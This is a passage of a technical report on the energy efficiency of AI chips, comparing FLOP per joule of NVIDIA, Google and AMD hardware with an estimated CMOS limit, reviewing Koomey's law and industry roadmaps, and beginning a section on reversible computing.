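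Chips also use energy to handle instructions. At 45 nanometres, a GPU needs about 30 pJ to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs, but only 1.5 pJ for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. NVIDIA reduced this overhead per operation by making each instruction do more work. Since 2017, a single instruction can multiply two small matrices. This takes 128 operations and 110 pJ, while the overhead is still 30 pJ. Dally puts the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so this method can save little more energy.

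### When data movement dominates

The share of energy an AI chip uses to move data depends on how many operations it performs on each number it fetches, so these figures alone don't show that AI chips use nearly all their energy this way.

In a large matrix multiplication, each number takes part in thousands of operations. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, studied the multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers on a B200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. With standard software, moving data to the processing cores took 17.9% of the energy:

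- 8.0% for reading the cache that the cores share
- 3.8% for reading HBM
- 3.1% for transfers between the two pieces of silicon that make up the GPU
- 3.0% for receiving the data at the cores

The other 82% went to arithmetic, instructions, constant background power and any data movement inside the cores. Eliminating the 17.9% would raise FLOP/J by only about 22%. Dally reports a similar pattern in an experimental NVIDIA AI accelerator, where most of the energy went into arithmetic.

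Generating text for a single user is the opposite case. For every new token, the chip must read all the weights it uses, and each weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition. With the coefficients from *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ and the arithmetic takes 1 pJ. Memory bandwidth also limits the H100's speed. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists its bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights per second. At two operations per weight, the chip reaches 0.3% of its peak FLOP/s.

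AI companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each weight read is used for all of them. Reading the weights takes as much energy as the arithmetic at about 180 simultaneous users, or about 54 with Wittig's lower figure for HBM. But the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, and sharing the weights doesn't reduce that.

Data movement uses most of the energy when a chip serves few users at high speed, while arithmetic and its immediate overhead use most of it in the large matrix multiplications that make up most of training.

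### FLOP/J of current chips

Calculating a chip's FLOP/J requires its power, which is uncertain for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. In its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA assumes 1.8 kW per GPU when it compares a four-GPU Rubin system with an older one, but lists no GPU power for the main 72-GPU rack. Tom's Hardware reports that the rating has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. The rack's 227 kW rating is consistent with either figure, since 72 GPUs would use 130 kW at 1.8 kW each and 166 kW at 2.3 kW each. The table uses 2.3 kW. At 1.8 kW, Rubin's FLOP/J would be 28% higher.

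All speeds are for dense operations. The last column compares each chip's efficiency with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of maximum CMOS efficiency, converted to the chip's precision using their assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

| Chip or site | Precision | Peak FLOP/s | Power | FLOP/J | Gap to the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | FP16 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² | 210-fold |
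| H100 GPU | FP8 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 2.8 × 10¹² | 420-fold |
| B200 GPU | FP4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 W | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 470-fold |
| Rubin GPU | FP16 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2,300 W | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
| Rubin GPU | FP8 | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 W | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150-fold |
| Rubin GPU | FP4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 W | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |
| Rubin site | FP16 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 100 MW | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180-fold |
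| Rubin site | FP8 | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 100 MW | 7.0 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
| Rubin site | FP4 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 100 MW | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340-fold |

The B200 row is approximate because it combines NVIDIA's stated speed for the Blackwell generation with the 1,000 W power limit of the GPU that Liu and colleagues tested. A Blackwell GPU with the same speed but a higher power limit would have a lower FLOP/J.

The table leaves out Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) because Google's comparison of them does not list their power. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peak FP4 speeds of 12.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the TPU 8t, designed for training, and 10.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the TPU 8i, designed for inference. They would match Rubin's FP4 efficiency if they used about 830 W and 660 W, respectively. Google claims that both chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood,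 the previous generation, but does not say at what precision. The 8t adds hardware for 4-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of its matrix unit. If Google compared 4-bit work on the new chip with 8-bit work on Ironwood, the narrower numbers could account for the whole improvement.

**Sparse figures.** For inference, NVIDIA gives the 100 MW site a higher FP4 speed of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. A footnote marks this figure as sparse, so it includes operations the chip skips by keeping only two of every four values.

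It is not yet clear how much this reduces accuracy. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, pointed out in July that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data and that discarding half the attention scores in a language model might do harm. NVIDIA later presented benchmarks at the Hot Chips conference in which sparse results stayed close to dense ones, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Even if the loss of accuracy proves small, the 2 × 10¹³ figure should not be compared with the estimated limit, because the limit applies only to operations that a chip actually performs.

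### Why chip and site figures don't mix

The Rubin site looks almost as efficient as a single GPU only because NVIDIA does not budget for every GPU to draw its full rated power at once. It fits 40,000 GPUs into 100 MW with MaxLPS, software that moves power between GPUs and racks as needed. NVIDIA illustrates this density with an inference workload. GPUs that spend much of their time waiting for memory use less than their rated power, but they also perform fewer operations than their rated peak. The site's FLOP/J figure therefore divides the GPUs' peak speed by the power budgeted for a different kind of work.

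GPUs reach their power limit during large matrix multiplications. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 coming out of idle drew up to about 1,100 W for a few hundred milliseconds and ran 13–21% faster than it could afterwards. It then lowered its clock frequency and voltage until power fell to 1,000 W. A short benchmark can therefore overstate the speed that a GPU sustains, and the GPU may not be able to reach its rated peak speed at its rated power.

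Under a power limit, saving energy also makes the chip faster. Liu and colleagues rewrote the matrix multiplication to move less data. Their version needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in NVIDIA's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner because the chip could run at a higher frequency. They estimate that NVIDIA's best software already reaches about 86% of the speed possible within the B200's power limit. Better software could therefore make this operation at most 16% faster on the same chip.

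Rubin's FP4 efficiency ranges from 0.9 to 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, depending on whether the power figure covers a GPU, a rack or a fully loaded site. That difference is larger than the improvement from the B200 to Rubin, so comparing a chip of one generation with a site of another can understate or overstate progress by a whole generation.

### What the gap means

On the site figures, the gap to the limit is about 340-fold at FP4 and 180-fold at FP16. The gap is larger at FP4 because going from FP16 to FP4 raises the converted limit 16-fold but Rubin's speed only 8.75-fold, so it doesn't mean that Rubin is worse at 4-bit arithmetic.

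The shortfall arises in the step from 8 to 4 bits, where the speed of Rubin doubles instead of quadrupling. Rubin's FP4 format also averages 4.5 bits per number because, as Dally explains, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor.

The estimated limit covers arithmetic and short wires, while a GPU's rated power also covers memory. Liu and colleagues found that HBM reads used 3.8% of the energy when a B200 did large 8-bit multiplications. If those reads kept using the same amount of energy and everything else fell to zero, the chip could become 26 times as efficient. All the data movement they measured used 17.9%, and if that stayed the same, the gain would be less than sixfold. Engineers can reduce this energy, as the rewritten multiplication did when it lowered the share of data movement to 12.6%.

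Part of the gap exists because companies want fast chips. Dally describes a 5-nanometre test chip that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit integer operations per joule, about six times Rubin's FP4 figure and about a fiftieth of the estimated limit. Half the inputs in the test were zeros, which raised the figure, and the chip has no DRAM.

The test chip also had to run slowly to reach this efficiency, at 0.46 V and 152 MHz; its maximum was 1,760 MHz at 1.05 V. At the low setting, matching one Rubin GPU's peak FP4 speed would take about 17,000 square millimetres of such circuits, the area of 21 H100 chips, and use about 370 W. Much of the energy saving from low voltage is therefore available with present transistors, but it requires paying for many times more silicon.

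### How much of the improvement comes from narrower numbers

Between the H100 and Rubin, GPU efficiency at FP16 rose only 23%, from 1.4 to 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J. If Rubin drew 1.8 kW per GPU, the increase would be 57%. Going from FP16 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin, however, improves efficiency 11-fold. A factor of 8.75 of this comes from using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers on Rubin.

Transistor counts help explain the small FP16 gain. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion. Power per transistor fell by 22%, from 8.8 to 6.8 nanowatts, while FP16 speed per transistor hardly changed.

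FP16 is a harsh test, though, because NVIDIA has increasingly designed its GPUs for narrower formats. At FP8, which both chips support, efficiency rose 2.7-fold. A user who moves from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin gains a factor of 5.4, which is this 2.7-fold improvement multiplied by a factor of 2 from the narrower format. Narrower formats therefore explain most of the improvement for a user who starts from FP16, but less than half of it for one who starts from FP8.

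Rubin's rated power may also make its FP16 efficiency look worse than it is. 64-bit work probably uses only a small part of Rubin's circuits and draws much less than the rated 2.3 kW, which would explain why 64-bit speed divided by rated power is 70% lower for Rubin than for the H100. 16-bit work could also draw less than the rated power, though by a smaller margin. Confirming this would require measuring power at each precision.

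Over a longer period, narrower numbers were the largest single factor. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally breaks down a 5,000-fold increase in the speed of a single NVIDIA GPU over 12 years:

| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Narrower numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work (calculated from the other factors) | about 13 |
| Manufacturing, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 |
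| Sparsity | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | 2 |

These factors describe speed per GPU rather than speed per watt. Using two pieces of silicon roughly doubles the power as well as the speed, and sparsity doesn't improve dense operations.

Narrower formats can't provide another 32-fold increase, because four-bit numbers have few bits left to remove. Dally expects future chips to use fewer than four, but says the next step will be harder than the earlier ones. Rubin can already use small lookup tables to store a model's weights in about 3.1 bits each. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it then multiplies them at FP8, so this format reduces memory traffic but doesn't reduce the energy used for arithmetic.

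### Losses outside the GPU

Besides AI chips, a data centre powers other processors, network switches and cooling. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPUs draw about 40% of the power in AI data centres, but other figures are higher. In Google's measurements of its Gemini assistant, accelerators used 58% of the energy. Rubin's power ratings give about the same share, assuming GPUs use 166 of a rack's 227 kW and racks use 80% of the site's power. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* puts the share of grid electricity that does useful AI work at about 60% in some data centres, though this may include equipment other than GPUs.

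Low utilisation causes a larger loss. Large training runs achieve around 20% of peak FLOP/s, even though Liu and colleagues report that the arithmetic units are busy for about 95% of clock cycles during large multiplications. Most of the loss must therefore occur outside these multiplications, for example during communication and restarts.

For a Rubin site at full rated power, the two losses combine as follows:

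1. A single GPU performs 7.6 × 10¹² FP8 operations per joule at its peak.
2. If GPUs receive 58% of the site's power, this falls to 4.4 × 10¹² per joule from the grid.
3. At 20% utilisation, it falls to 0.9 × 10¹² per joule.

The last figure is probably somewhat too low, because a GPU that is often idle uses less than its rated power. Even so, better software, networks and cooling could make a data centre several times more energy-efficient with the same chips.

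A cut in the power reserved for a rack can overstate the gain in energy efficiency. In tests with an inference workload, NVIDIA used MaxLPS to cut the power reserved for each Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kW without losing throughput, which allows 35% more racks on the same grid connection. This is valuable where power is scarce, but most of the saving is power that was reserved and not used, so the energy per operation may fall much less.

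For inference, tokens per joule is a more useful measure than FLOP/J. Ibarra and colleagues compared early Rubin results supplied by the cloud company CoreWeave with their own benchmarks of the GB300, a late Blackwell system. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many at around 200. Rubin's memory bandwidth, 2.8 times that of the GB300, is a likelier cause of this pattern than peak FLOP/J, which is the same at every serving speed.

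Those results come from a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. NVIDIA's headline claim of a tenfold gain depends on a weaker baseline, an earlier Blackwell system running software from 2025. NVIDIA also advertises a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt for its eight-GPU servers, but according to the small print, it compared sparse FP4 on Rubin with dense FP4 on the B200.

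## Historical records and industry roadmaps: how fast efficiency improves and whether it is slowing

From the 1940s until about 2000, the number of computations a computer could do per unit of energy doubled roughly every 1.6 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. The doubling time has since lengthened to about 2.6 years for ordinary computers, and estimates for AI chips range from 2 to 3 years. At those rates, AI chips would reach the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, about 200 times the H100's efficiency, between 2039 and 2046. Progress will probably slow before then, because several of the changes behind past gains can't happen again.

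### Koomey's law and its slowdown

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, compared computers ranging from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube machine of 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. They took most of their performance figures from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus and combined them with measurements of each machine's power at full load. They divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. This measure is similar to FLOP/J but covers the whole computer, including disk drives and losses in the power supply.

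Over the whole period, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. The efficiency of vacuum-tube machines improved slightly faster, doubling every 1.35 years up to 1958. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing tubes, the best new computers were about 100 times as efficient as the worst. Progress was then slower for a while, but from 1975 to 2009 the efficiency of PCs doubled every 1.52 years.

Speed and efficiency rose together because the same changes improved both. Smaller tubes had less capacitance and needed lower currents, and smaller transistors move fewer electrons. Designers also had to cut the power each component used, because heat made tubes unreliable and would have become unmanageable in densely packed chips.

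Koomey (2010) gives an R² of 0.983 for the trend, which means that a steady exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. This close fit hid a slowdown that appears when the years after 2000 are analysed separately. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey) reports a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period. Data from the chip company AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on the same line. An earlier version of the analysis, summarised in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (Koomey, 2015), put the doubling time at 2.7 years.

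The original fit looked so good because the slowdown was small relative to the whole record. Between 2000 and 2009, efficiency rose about 11-fold, whereas the old rate would have given 53-fold. That shortfall of a factor of five hardly affected a line fitted to a record spanning a factor of about a trillion. The 2011 paper predicted that efficiency would keep doubling every year and a half, although its data already included nearly a decade of slower progress.

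Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, while Katti and colleagues link the flattening of Koomey's law to chips approaching the lowest energy that CMOS can reach. The timing doesn't support the second explanation for the slowdown around 2000. At a doubling every 2.6 years, efficiency rose roughly 460-fold between 2000 and 2023, so at least that much improvement was still possible when progress slowed.

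Distance from a physical limit is a poor guide to the speed of progress. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become 10¹¹ times as efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had improved by a factor of about 40,000 by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million. They saw the remaining room as grounds for optimism, but voltage had stopped falling despite it.

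### What peak efficiency leaves out

Koomey's law describes efficiency at full load, which most computers seldom reach. Koomey and colleagues report that typical business servers approach full load only 5 to 15% of the time. *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016), which Koomey wrote with Samuel Naffziger of AMD for Electronic Design, gives 1 to 2% for most devices. A computer's idle energy use can therefore matter more than its peak efficiency.

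Koomey and Naffziger defined a separate "typical-use" efficiency that includes idle and standby power. They expected it to double about every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020, based partly on AMD's own product plans. AI data centres can't gain nearly as much from cutting idle and standby power, because their owners try to keep the chips busy. Peak efficiency and utilisation matter more in these data centres.

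Supercomputers also run near full load, and their official rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic can't inflate their progress. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the highest efficiency among ranked machines doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Their data covered 9,682 entries from thirty lists, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Peak performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so the leading machines needed more power.

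*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best supercomputer efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years. Progress sped up after 2019, when more of the top machines used GPUs, but the last lists in the study showed little improvement. Switching to GPUs raised efficiency, but supercomputers that already use them can't repeat that gain.

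### The record for AI chips

The most widely used estimate for AI chips comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), which found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled about every two years. The most efficient chip in the data was Meta's MTIA accelerator, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers, ahead of the H100. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* had found longer doubling times of 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.7 years for GPUs in general. Over a decade, efficiency would improve 29-fold at 40% a year, but only 10-fold if it doubled every three years.

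The estimates differ partly because they cover different chips. The newer one covers leading hardware, including TPUs, which Google designs specifically for AI, while the older one covers GPUs, many of which also have to handle graphics or scientific computing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that some users want fast AI training while others need high precision, and that designers have to trade one against the other.

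The two figures also use different number formats. Ho and colleagues say the 2.7-year figure is for 32-bit numbers. The 40% figure uses 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, the units that run the matrix instructions NVIDIA introduced in 2017. A trend that spans 2017 includes a large one-time jump in efficiency.

Another Epoch AI analysis, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), suggests how much the jump contributed. It estimates that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and special number formats. AI chips have also come to use more power, so without the new cores and formats, efficiency must have grown by less than 36% a year. The two analyses don't cover exactly the same chips, but the comparison suggests that the 40% rate depends on changes in how chips do arithmetic.

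The efficiency of whole systems has risen a little more slowly than 40% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance per watt at 16 bits rose 34% a year. It also reports that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, mostly because their electrical power doubled each year.

| Record | Period | Doubling time | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 83-fold |
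| Computers after the slowdown | from 2000 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Most efficient supercomputers, 64-bit | 2008–2023 | 2.3 years | 21-fold |
| GPUs, 32-bit | about 15 years to 2023 | 2.7 years | 13-fold |
| AI supercomputers, 16-bit | to 2025 | 2.4 years | 19-fold |
| Leading AI chips, 16-bit on tensor cores | to 2024 | 2.1 years | 29-fold |

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave an efficiency improvement rate of roughly 40% a year in autumn 2026. NVIDIA's specifications allow a rough check, since 40% a year would give a 3.8-fold gain over the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin.

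| Comparison, H100 to Rubin | Gain in FLOP/J | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.23-fold | 5% |
| FP8 on both | 2.7-fold | 28% |
| Narrowest format on each, FP8 to FP4 | 5.4-fold | 52% |
| FP16 to FP4 | 11-fold | 82% |

NVIDIA has kept up with the 40% trend only for users who switched to number formats with fewer bits. At FP8, the doubling time was 2.8 years, close to Epoch AI's older estimate, which showed slower improvement. At FP16, Rubin's rated efficiency is lower than the figure Rahman gave for MTIA in 2024, although using rated power probably understates Rubin's efficiency.

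A public forecast shows the same difficulty. Jacob Cannell, who argued that GPUs are near the end of CMOS scaling, gave a 65% chance that operations per joule would rise about 10-fold by 2028 and a 10% chance that they would rise about 100-fold. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a blog post revisiting his prediction, puts the growth so far at about 2.9-fold for both 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer operations. At that pace, the gain would be roughly 8-fold by 2028. The estimate came from the AI model Claude, and the post warns that the forecast is hard to grade because so much chip capacity has moved to narrower formats.

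FLOP-based trends can also understate progress in inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure total capacity rather than efficiency, but they suggest that newer chips improved more at running agents than in FLOP/s.

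### When the trend would reach the limit

The number of years a given gain takes is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a 207-fold gain at 40% a year, this is ln 207 / ln 1.4, or about 16 years. The table counts from 2023 and covers the 50- to 1,000-fold range that Ho and colleagues consider likely and the 10-fold gain that Frank and Edwards expect from better devices.

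| Gain over the H100 | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 50-fold | 2035 | 2038 | 2040 |
| 207-fold | 2039 | 2044 | 2046 |
| 1,000-fold | 2044 | 2050 | 2053 |

The dates depend only weakly on the limit. If efficiency improves 40% a year, a 1,000-fold limit takes nine years longer to reach than a 50-fold limit, even though it is 20 times as high.

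They are much more sensitive to the growth rate, which depends on numerical precision. The limit applies to a fixed number of bits, while the 40% trend comes partly from changes of number format. A consistent calculation would use the same precision for both. At FP8, Rubin is about 150-fold below the estimated limit, and closing that gap at the 28% a year that NVIDIA has achieved at FP8 would take 20 years, until 2046. At FP16, the gap is 170-fold and recent progress was 5% a year, so the same method gives about a century. The century is not a realistic forecast, since NVIDIA has not been trying to improve FP16, but it shows how much the extrapolation depends on the number format.

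*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) instead extends the trend to the Landauer bound, and says that the original Koomey's law would reach it by around 2050. This is roughly right if an 8-bit multiplication erases one bit in each of 320 gates, because the H100 would then need 29 more years at a doubling every 1.57 years. However, the original rate ended around 2000, and at a doubling every 2.6 years the same improvement would take 48 years. Conventional CMOS would reach its own limit long before either date.

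### Why progress would probably slow first

These dates assume that the last doubling before the limit takes no longer than the first. The last would probably take longer, because designers make the easiest changes first. They have already made most of the savings available from larger instructions and narrower numbers. In the model of Ho and colleagues, most of the remaining gain has to come from lower capacitance and lower voltage, and voltage has hardly fallen for twenty years.

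Memory is another obstacle. *The pace of progress 4 years later* notes that the newest manufacturing processes from TSMC and Intel will raise the density of SRAM, the memory on the chip, by slightly less than 20%, after a long period with little change. If memory cells hardly shrink, the wires between memory and arithmetic circuits stay almost as long. DRAM density still grows, but only about twofold per decade.

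A gradual slowdown can have a large effect. If efficiency grows at 40% a year in 2023 and the growth rate then falls in proportion to the number of doublings left before the limit, chips in 2039 would be only 29 times as efficient as the H100. An unchanged trend would reach the full 207-fold gain by then. There is no particular reason to expect this exact curve, and progress could also continue at 40% a year for some years and then stop abruptly.

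Historical trends have some predictive value. Koomey's law continued through the change from tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors, even though engineers in each era could not have known what would come next. The slower trend since 2000 has continued for two decades without Dennard scaling. But some of this regularity came from coordination. Koomey and colleagues cite management scholar Ethan Mollick's argument that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because engineers used it to decide how fast they needed to innovate. Coordination can keep an industry on schedule only while improvements are available.

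### What industry roadmaps expect

Roadmaps give a more direct view of the next 15 years because they list the planned changes to transistors and wires. The best-known is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) from the engineering society IEEE. Its chapter on conventional chips, "More Moore", sets requirements for logic and memory in high-volume manufacturing, according to the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024). The latest version listed on IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page is a 2025 update.

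The 2022 edition, which Ho and colleagues used for their model, implies only a small saving by 2037. If the length of short wires shrinks with the gate pitch, from 48 to 38 nm, and the voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 V, the energy of those wires falls by a factor of:

(48/38) × (0.7/0.6)² ≈ 1.7

A 1.7-fold improvement over 15 years is less than 4% a year. This is close to the factor of 2 that Frank and Edwards expected from the roadmap. By their figures, better devices made supercomputers about 200 times as efficient between 1997 and 2022, or 24% a year. To keep growing at 40% a year until 2037, overall efficiency would have to rise about 156-fold, and better chip design would have to supply a factor of 90.

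According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the IRDS has pushed back its forecast for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. The roadmap attributes the delay partly to other improvements that reduce the need for narrower wires, such as delivering power from the back of the chip. Although the delay doesn't mean that progress has stopped, it shows that roadmap dates are uncertain even a few years ahead.

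The Belgian research centre imec publishes its own roadmap. Tom's Hardware reports that in the 2026 version, the gate pitch stays at 42 nm from the A10 generation onwards, and further density gains come from stacking transistors and other layout changes. Wccftech dates A10 to 2031 and lists wire pitches that fall from 24–26 nm in 2025 to 12–16 nm in 2037. Narrower wires save energy mainly by letting designers place circuits closer together, and stacking has a similar effect. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area shortens the typical distance between them by a factor of 1.4, which would cut wire energy by about 30% but leave the voltage unchanged.

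IBM has demonstrated one such design. TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* describes a stacked chip with 100 billion transistors, at twice the density of IBM's 2-nanometre device from 2021. It offers either 50% more speed or 70% better energy efficiency. If manufacturers achieve that 70% gain between the 2-nanometre chips of 2025 and the 7-ångström generation, which imec's roadmap places in 2034, efficiency will rise by 6% a year. TechInsights thinks the design extends the visible roadmap to somewhere between 2040 and 2050.

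Voltage could fall somewhat further than the roadmap suggests, because newer transistors vary less. Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys, quoted by Lammers in Semiconductor Digest, says the width of a FinFET's fin varies by about 0.6 nm, while the channel of a gate-all-around transistor varies by less than 0.2 nm. This makes threshold voltages more uniform, so designers need a smaller safety margin. Lowering the supply from 0.6 to 0.5 V would save another 31% of the switching energy, equal to only about one year of progress at the 40% rate.

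Specialists mostly agree on the direction of progress but differ in how optimistic they sound about it. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, conclude from measures of speed and energy that progress may slow but will not stop soon. After a major transistor conference, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, wrote that improvements in scaling and power had slowed to a crawl and that huge research efforts now produce small gains. Both descriptions are consistent with devices improving efficiency by 4 to 6% a year.

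### The 1,000-fold target for 2035

Some targets are far more ambitious than the roadmaps. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI training and inference to become 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Researchers from NVIDIA, Google, AMD, OpenAI and many universities contributed to the paper.

Their measure is "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability or task performance per unit of energy, so it includes gains from smaller models and better software as well as better chips. It also includes gains from hardware that the CMOS limit doesn't cover, such as optical links, analogue computing inside memory and new transistor materials.

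A gain of this size from chips alone would probably be impossible with conventional CMOS. A chip 1,000 times as efficient as Rubin at FP4 would perform 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, about three times the central estimate of the limit. The uncertainty that Ho and colleagues report implies roughly a one-in-four chance that the true limit is that high.

The target is less extreme when all sources of improvement are counted. If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips become 29 times as efficient in ten years. Chen and colleagues estimate that utilisation in real deployments is only 5 to 20%, and raising it from 20 to 60% could add up to another factor of 3. Models would then have to do the same work with about a twelfth of the computation. If chip efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, models would need to improve 26-fold. Chen and colleagues think that models 10 to 100 times smaller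 could match today's in selected fields, so improvements of this size are at least plausible for some tasks.

Tunguz, in *Intelligence per watt*, summarises a study by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and others, which found that intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7, equivalent to about 30% a year for chips. If both trends continued for ten years, intelligence per watt would rise more than 4,000-fold, with chips contributing a factor of only 14. The study covers only two years and models small enough to run on local devices, so it is weak evidence for a decade of progress across AI.

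*AI+HW 2035* also calls for funding and national research programmes, which gives its authors a reason to set a high target. People can measure intelligence in many ways, so they could disagree in 2035 about whether the field had met the target.

### AMD's goals

Company goals have shorter deadlines and clearer baselines. TechRadar's *Same compute, fewer resources* reports that AMD aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which requires a 65% improvement each year. In August 2026 the company said it had reached about a 4-fold improvement, ahead of the 3-fold it had planned for that point. Its previous goal was a 30-fold improvement for a single computing node between 2020 and 2025, and it achieved 38-fold.

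This record makes the new goal credible, but AMD chooses the baseline and the measure, and ties company-wide bonuses to progress. Rack efficiency also includes gains from memory and networking, so it can rise faster than a chip's FLOP/J.

TechRadar's chip specifications are consistent with a 4-fold gain. AMD's MI300X GPU, the basis of the 2024 baseline, performs up to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second at 750 W, or 3.5 × 10¹² per joule. The newer MI455X is 7.7 to 15.4 times as fast and uses three times the power, which makes it 2.6 to 5.1 times as efficient. The lower figure is probably for 8-bit numbers and the higher one for 4-bit numbers. If so, the gain at constant precision was 2.6-fold, similar to NVIDIA's from the H100 to Rubin.

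| Projection or target | What it counts | Gain | Per year | Does it fit within the estimated CMOS limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDS, 2022 edition | Transistors and short wires | 1.7-fold over 15 years | 4% | Yes |
| AMD, 2024–2030 | A whole rack | 20-fold | 65% | Yes |
| *AI+HW 2035* | Models, software and hardware | 1,000-fold over ten years | 100% | Probably only if models, software or new technologies supply much of it |

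If the whole 20-fold gain came from the chip, with no change of precision, AMD's GPUs would reach 7 × 10¹³ FP8 operations per joule in 2030. That is 17-fold below the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, but twice the practical limit of 3.5 × 10¹³ that Frank and Edwards derived for 8-bit operations. If AMD meets its goal and a factor of two comes from switching to 4-bit numbers, its chips will just reach Frank and Edwards's limit by 2030.

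## Laboratory prototypes: chips that recover energy or move data differently

The efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated applies to digital chips that store data as electric charge, lose the energy used each time they switch, and keep memory separate from logic. Chips without one of these features could exceed that ceiling, and researchers have built small prototypes. Energy recovery has the most theoretical potential because it reduces losses in both transistors and wires without shrinking them. It combines reversible logic, which avoids erasing information, with adiabatic switching, which charges circuits gradually.

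### Computing without erasing

An ordinary AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can do any computation without such losses:

1. Run the computation with gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, and keep every intermediate result in memory that starts out blank.
2. Copy the answer to another blank area. This erases nothing, because the area held no information.
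3. Run the computation backwards. Each step undoes an earlier one, until the working memory is blank again.

The procedure leaves only the input and the answer. It takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for the intermediate results. Bennett later found versions that use less memory by undoing the work in segments, but they take more steps.

The Toffoli gate can replace an AND gate in such a computer. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

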